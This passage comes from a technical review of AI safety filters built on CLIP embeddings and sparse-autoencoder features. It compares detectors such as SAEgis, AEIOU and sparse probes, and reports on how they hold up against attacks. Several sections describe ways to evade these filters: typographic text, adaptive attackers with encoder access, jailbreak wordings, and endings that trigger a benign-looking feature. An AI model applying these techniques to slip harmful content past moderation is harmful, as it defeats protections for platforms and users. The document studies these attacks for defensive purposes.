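These experiments all measured recognition of objects or other visual attributes, and none tested a safety filter. Hufe and colleagues mention content moderation as a use of CLIP but do not test it. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) includes attacks on LAION's detector, but they use optimised pixel changes instead of writing. It is therefore unknown how far written words can shift the scores of deployed filters, or whether switching off heads would help.

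In the closest available test, Hufe and colleagues applied Dyslexify to a CLIP model for skin lesions, which classified images as benign or malignant. As with a safety verdict, there were two possible answers, and a miss could cause serious harm. Added text lowered the model's accuracy from 77.8% to 55.2%, and switching off the selected heads brought it back to 70.9%. On another set of lesion images, with seven diagnoses, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 19.5% and recovered only to 24.4%.

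Existing filters would also need adjusting. Switching off heads changes the embeddings of ordinary images too. A shift that leaves an object classifier's choice unchanged can still change whether Stable Diffusion's checker flags an image, so developers would have to recalibrate its thresholds. LAION's detector was trained on unmodified embeddings and might need retraining. Both filters use OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but Dyslexify and the November study used models trained on LAION's data, so developers would also have to find the relevant heads in OpenAI's encoder.

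### What a filter loses when it can't read

Hufe and colleagues tested their modified models on pictures of single words, with a list of possible answers for each. Accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points. ViT-L, for example, fell from about 66% to 35.5% with the shorter lists. They advise against using these models where reading is useful. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much their method reduces reading accuracy.

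The text in an image may be the part a safety filter needs to catch, such as a threat painted on a wall or the slogan that many hateful memes put over an ordinary picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a neuron that responds to both hate speech and sexual content, so at least some versions of CLIP hold this kind of information in a form a filter could use. Because the selected heads respond to scrambled characters much as they do to words, switching them off would remove information about slurs as well as about harmless text such as shop signs.

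How much a filter loses when text reading is switched off depends on its purpose. Stable Diffusion's checker covers only sexual concepts, and its designers might accept the loss in return for fewer errors caused by text. Q16 is meant to recognise offensive images in general, so the loss would matter more. CLIP's reading ability is also already limited. Goh and colleagues found no case where the versions they studied understood words in a non-Latin script, although the models could recognise the script. A filter built on one of those versions may miss a threat written in Arabic or Chinese even with text reading left on.

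An operator could avoid the choice by handling words and pictures separately. Text-recognition software would transcribe any writing and pass it to a text filter, while the image filter would judge the picture with the writing blurred. Another option is to compute two scores, one with the text heads on and one with them off, and block the image if either is too high. This could make it harder to hide an unsafe picture with harmless words, and the score with the heads on could still respond to a written threat. However, the second option would not prevent false alarms caused by harmless text, and these studies tested neither option on a safety filter. A useful test would need three sets of images: unsafe pictures with harmless words added, safe pictures with harmless words, and harmless scenes in which the writing itself breaks the rules.

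## Whether feature-based detectors are harder to evade than ordinary ones

The experiments on typographic attacks changed what CLIP computes. A detector can also use features without changing the encoder, by basing its verdict on selected features instead of the full embedding. An attack that makes an unsafe input look harmless overall might still leave traces in particular features. A detector that relies on a few relevant features might also give an attacker fewer irrelevant ones to exploit.

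Features calculated from the final embedding can't contain information that the embedding lacks. A feature-based detector can therefore improve on an ordinary one only by using the embedding's information better, or by taking its features from earlier in the encoder, before the encoder blends them into the final embedding.

### Detecting altered images

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* introduces SAEgis, a detector for the small vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders at nine points in the model, each with 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. They then compared 800 clean images with 100 that an attacker had altered to make the model misdescribe them. For each image, every feature got the score

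highest activation × log(1 + number of patches where the feature is active)

The logarithm stops a feature that is faintly active everywhere from outweighing one that is strongly active in a few places. SAEgis keeps the 256 features whose average score rises most when images are altered. For a new image, it counts how many of the 256 are active in an average patch, and flags the image if the count exceeds a level that 98% of clean images stay below. The intended false alarm rate is therefore 2%, but SAEgis sets the level from only 100 clean images, so the level depends on the two or three with the highest counts.

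The main comparison is with a "dense" detector, which uses the model's raw activations. It averages them over clean images and over altered ones, and classifies a new image by its similarity to the two averages. Both detectors come in a version that uses one layer and a version that combines three. The table gives average results in percent, with the last column in percentage points:

| Detector | Precision, familiar kind of image | Recall, familiar kind of image | Precision, new kind of image | Recall, new kind of image | Change in recall on a new attack |
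|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one layer | 98.3 | 88.4 | 67.8 | 92.5 | −43.3 |
| Dense, three layers | 97.6 | 98.6 | 71.4 | 99.9 | −1.5 |
| SAEgis, one layer | 98.1 | 89.9 | 93.3 | 85.3 | −46.6 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.7 | 97.0 | 93.1 | 96.2 | −1.0 |

On familiar kinds of image, SAEgis had no clear advantage over detectors that use raw activations. Against a new attack, both one-layer detectors lost almost half their recall, while both three-layer detectors lost almost none. Combining layers therefore preserved recall whether the detector used features or raw activations. SAEgis did better when the kind of image changed, for example from everyday photographs to medical images.

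With a new kind of image, SAEgis raises far fewer false alarms than the three-layer dense detector. Half of the test images were clean, so the false alarm rate can be calculated from each test's precision and recall. It averages about 8% for SAEgis and 47% for the dense detector. But 8% is four times the intended rate, and in SAEgis's worst test the rate was 22%. At the average rate, if 1 upload in 1,000 were altered, only about 1 in 80 of the images SAEgis flagged would be altered.

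The dense detector is also a fairly weak baseline. It only compares averages, and the comparison did not include a linear probe trained on the same activations. Sparse features are not the only way to keep false alarms down. An older method, which trains a classifier on the model's attention patterns, had higher precision than SAEgis on new kinds of image (96.8%), though its recall was 70.4%.

The researchers also tried using the autoencoder's reconstruction error to detect altered images, but the error was almost the same for clean and altered images. An auditor of an image filter therefore can't assume that an image with a low reconstruction error is unaltered.

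SAEgis detects altered images, regardless of what they show. It should pass an unaltered unsafe photograph, so a platform would also need a content filter. The tested attacks were not designed to evade SAEgis, and the researchers report no test in which an attacker tried to keep the 256 features inactive.

### Reading attention heads before their outputs mix

*AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looks for unsafe content in prompts to image generators. It takes its features from the attention heads of the generator's text encoder, before the encoder combines their outputs.

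Adding the outputs of several heads together can hide a signal that is present in one of them. Suppose one head adds 2 in some direction when a prompt is violent, and another subtracts 2 in the same direction because the prompt also mentions a family. The sum is 0, the same as for a prompt with neither property, but a detector that reads the first head separately still gets the 2. When Wang and colleagues plotted the outputs of individual CLIP heads, some heads separated violent prompts from harmless ones but didn't separate sexual prompts from harmless ones, and others did the reverse. In a plot of the final embeddings, harmless and unsafe prompts overlapped considerably.

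For each head, AEIOU finds the direction that most separates the average unsafe prompt from the average harmless prompt, relative to the spread within each group. It scores a prompt by averaging the prompt's projections onto these directions across all heads and layers. Unlike an autoencoder's features, these directions come from labelled examples, and each need not match a single concept.

Wang and colleagues trained AEIOU on 2,000 prompts and tested it on over 33,000 others. On CLIP's text encoder, it detected 98.3% of unsafe prompts and flagged 0.85% of harmless ones, taking well under a millisecond per prompt. GuardT2I detected 71.0% with 7.8% false alarms, and Latent Guard detected 50.2% with 14.0%. A version of AEIOU trained without adversarial prompts did almost as well, and one trained on 10 prompts still detected 91.7%, with 2.8% false alarms.

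The harmless prompts were all captions of everyday photographs, and the researchers had removed any that contained sensitive words. The unsafe prompts came mostly from users of image generators, an internet forum and attack software, so some of the separation may come from writing style. The results also don't establish that the final embedding had lost the signal, because a classifier can find differences that aren't visible in a two-dimensional plot. SafeGuider uses only the final embedding, and it missed few attack prompts in its developers' tests. A fairer test would train a linear probe on the final embedding with the same 2,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues compared AEIOU with eight systems, but none of them was a probe of this kind.

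They did test attackers who adapted to the defence. One attacker could only submit prompts and see the results. The other had a copy of the text encoder and knew how AEIOU worked. Each tried to obtain unsafe pictures for 100 target prompts. The table gives success rates in percent, first as judged by people and then by a classifier. ESD is an earlier defence that retrains the generator so that it struggles to draw unsafe content:

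| Protection | Attacker who sees only results | Attacker with a copy of the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Check for sensitive words | 46 / 48 | 75 / 79 |
| ESD | 5 / 7 | 10 / 13 |
| AEIOU | 0 / 0 | 28 / 31 |
| AEIOU, retrained | 0 / 0 | 6 / 7 |
| AEIOU with ESD | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

For the retrained version, Wang and colleagues added 25 successful attack prompts to the training set and gave them extra weight. The paper does not make clear whether the attacker then started again against the new version. If not, the 7% success rate may be too low. Even zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

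Access to the encoder, which attackers often have, raised their success rate against AEIOU from zero to nearly a third. SafeGuider reports a success rate below 2% for its own adaptive attack. The two papers used different attacks and prompts, so these results don't prove that SafeGuider is stronger, but they give no sign that reading individual attention heads, as AEIOU does, makes a detector harder to evade than reading the final embedding, as SafeGuider does.

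### A changed word can rewrite the list of features

A sparse autoencoder keeps only some of its features active, which makes the list of active features sensitive to small changes in the input. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the strongest feature, and two features have strengths of 0.51 and 0.50. If a small change to the input lowers the first by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01, the list changes completely. The total for a linear probe that gives both features equal weight stays at 1.01.

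Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect in the language models Gemma 2 (two sizes) and Llama 3 8B. An optimiser searched for the token that changed the features most when it replaced one token of a text or was added at the end. The texts came from four datasets, including one of harmful requests.

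After the change, only about 20% to 30% of the most active features were still among the most active. The optimiser could also target single features. It succeeded with over 60% of those the researchers selected, and with about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. It failed with features that were already barely active, many of which may never respond to any input.

The underlying activations changed much less. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on them to recognise properties such as whether a request was harmful. The changed texts raised the probes' miss rate by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The probes could therefore still detect the meaning, even though most of the listed features had changed.

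This comparison favours the probes because the optimiser targeted the features, not the probes. An attacker who targeted a probe directly could do much more damage, as PGD did to the CLIP-based image filters. A detector that adds up hundreds of features might also keep working when most of the top few are replaced. The result is more worrying for explanations, because someone could change the concepts that an auditor sees as the reason for a filter's verdict without changing the verdict.

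Even a harmless edit, replacing one word with a synonym, removed about 30% of the features from the list, though it never switched any individually targeted feature on or off. Li and colleagues tested only language models, so it is unknown how easily someone could change the features of a CLIP image embedding while barely changing the embedding itself. They say their findings are not an argument against sparse autoencoders, and suggest developing ways to filter out the unreliable features.

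### Whether features predict a detector's mistakes

Even unstable features could help a defender if they change in predictable ways. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) gave language models the same 1,000 prompts with added context, different formatting or small edits, and recorded which features repeatedly moved in the same direction. Across 27 autoencoders for eight models, added context and formatting always had a stronger effect than changes to punctuation or single words.

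They then trained linear safety classifiers on the features of two models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. For such a classifier,

change in score = w₁ × (change in feature 1) + w₂ × (change in feature 2) + …

where each w is the weight of a feature. A feature with a weight of 2 that moves by 0.01 changes the score by 0.02. One with a weight of 0.5 that moves by 0.2 changes it by 0.10. An auditor who checked only the features with the largest weights could therefore miss the ones that cause the mistakes. In the experiment, the features that moved consistently changed the score about twice as much, on average, as those with the largest weights.

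Mei and Ma used this to predict which prompts the classifiers would repeatedly get wrong after rewording. They evaluated the predictions by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance between the original score and the threshold gave an AUC of 0.863 for one classifier and 0.901 for the other. Adding the contributions of the consistently moving features raised these to 0.935 and 0.958.

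But using every feature's contribution, which amounts to averaging the whole classifier's results over the same rewordings, gave 0.965 and 0.964. An operator who only wants to identify fragile inputs can do so slightly more accurately without looking at individual features, though the features help explain why an input is fragile. None of the rewordings came from an attacker, so the study did not test whether features predict deliberate evasion.

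### Sparse probes against ordinary probes

Researchers have compared feature-based and ordinary classifiers more thoroughly on language models than on images. A sparse probe is a linear probe that uses only a few autoencoder features. If those features match real concepts, the probe should be less likely to learn accidental patterns from its training data and work better on unfamiliar inputs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether adding sparse probes to a set of five ordinary methods improved accuracy on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The probes used 16 or 128 features, and the researchers used held-out data to choose the best method for each task. They chose sparse probes for 14 tasks, but adding the probes slightly lowered average accuracy on new data. The probes also gave no consistent gain when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or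 wrongly labelled.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on eight tasks with unfamiliar test data, such as text in another language. SAEgis had the opposite result on new kinds of image, but it looks for traces of tampering, while the probes look for meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues also used trained probes as their baseline, which is stronger than SAEgis's baseline of comparison with two averages.

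Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar gap in a test closer to content filtering. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, some of which used jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. The test set had different jailbreaks, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for words in a harmful text. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. Sparse probes needed about 20 features to fit the training data and did distinctly worse on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

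Limiting the number of features doesn't explain all of this. Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, and those probes did worse on unfamiliar requests too. The autoencoder had evidently discarded some of the information about harmful intent. A filter built on CLIP features could lose information the same way, particularly if its autoencoder was trained on images with little unsafe content.

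An earlier comparison at Anthropic was more favourable to features. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) describes preliminary work on classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests about biological weapons. Feature-based and ordinary classifiers performed about equally well on most datasets. On requests translated into other languages or written in a code, the feature-based classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary one. The autoencoder that supplied the features was trained on extra biology text, which improved the results on most datasets.

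Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the residual alone, and it did about as well as the others. They suspect that the training penalty makes feature strengths too small, which leaves part of each feature in the residual. Whatever the cause, ignoring the residual may make a detector lose usable signal and an auditor miss part of what an ordinary filter responds to.

In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to how people read such comparisons. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better sparse probes, because the experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on few concepts. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person use the feature names to exclude irrelevant concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in its own right, and that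 such a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to Marks's test on three tasks where the sparse probes had done badly. One language model described each probe's eight main features, and another ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. The melanoma study, in which retraining removed most of a classifier's dependence on a red tint, is a stronger example of the same approach. Both benefits came from correcting a known flaw, and a developer can also do that for an ordinary classifier.

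### What a readable feature gives an attacker

Bricken and colleagues noticed that their feature-based classifier treated a feature that responded to instructions about the format of academic writing as strong evidence that a request was harmless. In the synthetic training data, such instructions happened to appear mostly in harmless requests.

The researchers used this knowledge to attack the feature-based classifier. They added each of three endings that activated the feature to 300 harmful requests that both classifiers had recognised. Almost all of the 900 results then passed as harmless. The ordinary classifier, which did not use the autoencoder, failed in the same way because it had learned from data with the same accidental pattern. When the researchers instead designed endings from the ordinary classifier's largest weights, most of the harmful requests were still recognised.

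Studying features revealed a weakness that was hard to find from the raw weights, and this made both classifiers easier to evade. A defender could use the same discovery to collect more balanced training data. But deleting the feature and retraining lowered accuracy on several test datasets, probably because they contained the same pattern.

### Whether overlapping features cause the weakness

There is a theoretical reason to think that cleaner features would make a model harder to attack. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so each one partly overlaps with others. If a feature has direction v₁ and strength a₁, a probe along v₁ gives

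a₁ + a₂(v₂ · v₁) + a₃(v₃ · v₁) + …

when every direction has length 1. The first term is the feature's own strength and the rest is interference. On ordinary inputs most features are inactive, so the interference stays small. An attacker can make it add up. If 200 unrelated features each have a dot product of 0.05 with a filter's reference vector, raising each of them by 0.005 adds 200 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.05 to the dot product. That is enough to change many verdicts, though no single feature has moved noticeably.

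Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied attacks on small artificial networks, where they could calculate the most effective attack from the overlaps between features. The changes found by projected gradient descent (PGD) had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. When the network had enough dimensions to keep every class separate, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Attacks made for one network also worked on others with similar overlaps, and their success rate rose from 5% to 98% as the training data pushed separately trained networks towards the same arrangement of features.

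The link between feature overlap and attacks was weaker in image classifiers. When Stevinson and colleagues represented ten image classes in a final layer with only two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Both correlations come from successful attacks, so attacks still worked when the final layer had as many dimensions as classes. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

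Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. They then examined versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more resistant versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. They could not test the reverse, whether reducing superposition would make ResNet18 more robust, because nobody has a method for reducing it directly in a real network.

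Even if this theory is right, splitting an embedding into features does not remove the overlap, because the encoder has already mixed the features before the autoencoder receives the embedding. Suppose an attack moves the embedding by Δ and changes a filter's score by w · Δ = −0.04. An auditor might divide that change into −0.010 for skin, −0.005 for swimwear and −0.025 for the residual. The parts still add up to −0.04, so the attack still works. The defender has to change the filter or the encoder to stop it.

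### Passing the computation through the features

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted a sparse autoencoder into a middle layer of each of six language models, so that every later layer received only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original activations. They then used two published methods to search for text that would make the models answer harmful requests. The attacker had full access to the modified models, including the autoencoder.

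The median success rate of the first attack, which follows the model's gradients, fell from 55.0% to 19.05%. The rate for the second, which does not use gradients, fell from 19.35% to 9.7%. The second result matters because an autoencoder might only make gradients less useful to an attacker, without removing the weakness. However, according to a figure caption in the paper, the same numbers come from attacks developed on the unmodified models, which would be weaker evidence. Both attacks predate the defence, and one designed for it might succeed more often.

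On one version of Gemma 2, attacks succeeded far more often when more features were active. Saiyed and colleagues reused attacks that they had developed on unmodified models, and 0.9% succeeded with about 11 features active, compared with 21.2% with about 310. They also found that middle layers gave the best compromise between robustness and ordinary performance. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports a related defence, in which removing selected feature directions made a language model more resistant to harmful adversarial prompts without harming its general reasoning.

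An embedding-based image filter could do the equivalent by scoring the rebuilt embedding and ignoring the residual. No published work appears to have tested this against an attacker. If image filters behave like these language models, most of the protection would come from keeping very few features, which also discards the most information. SpLiCE's short word lists, for example, made CLIP noticeably less accurate on everyday objects. The hierarchical autoencoders that rebuilt CLIP's embeddings almost perfectly would lose much less information, but they would also preserve nearly all of an attacker's changes.
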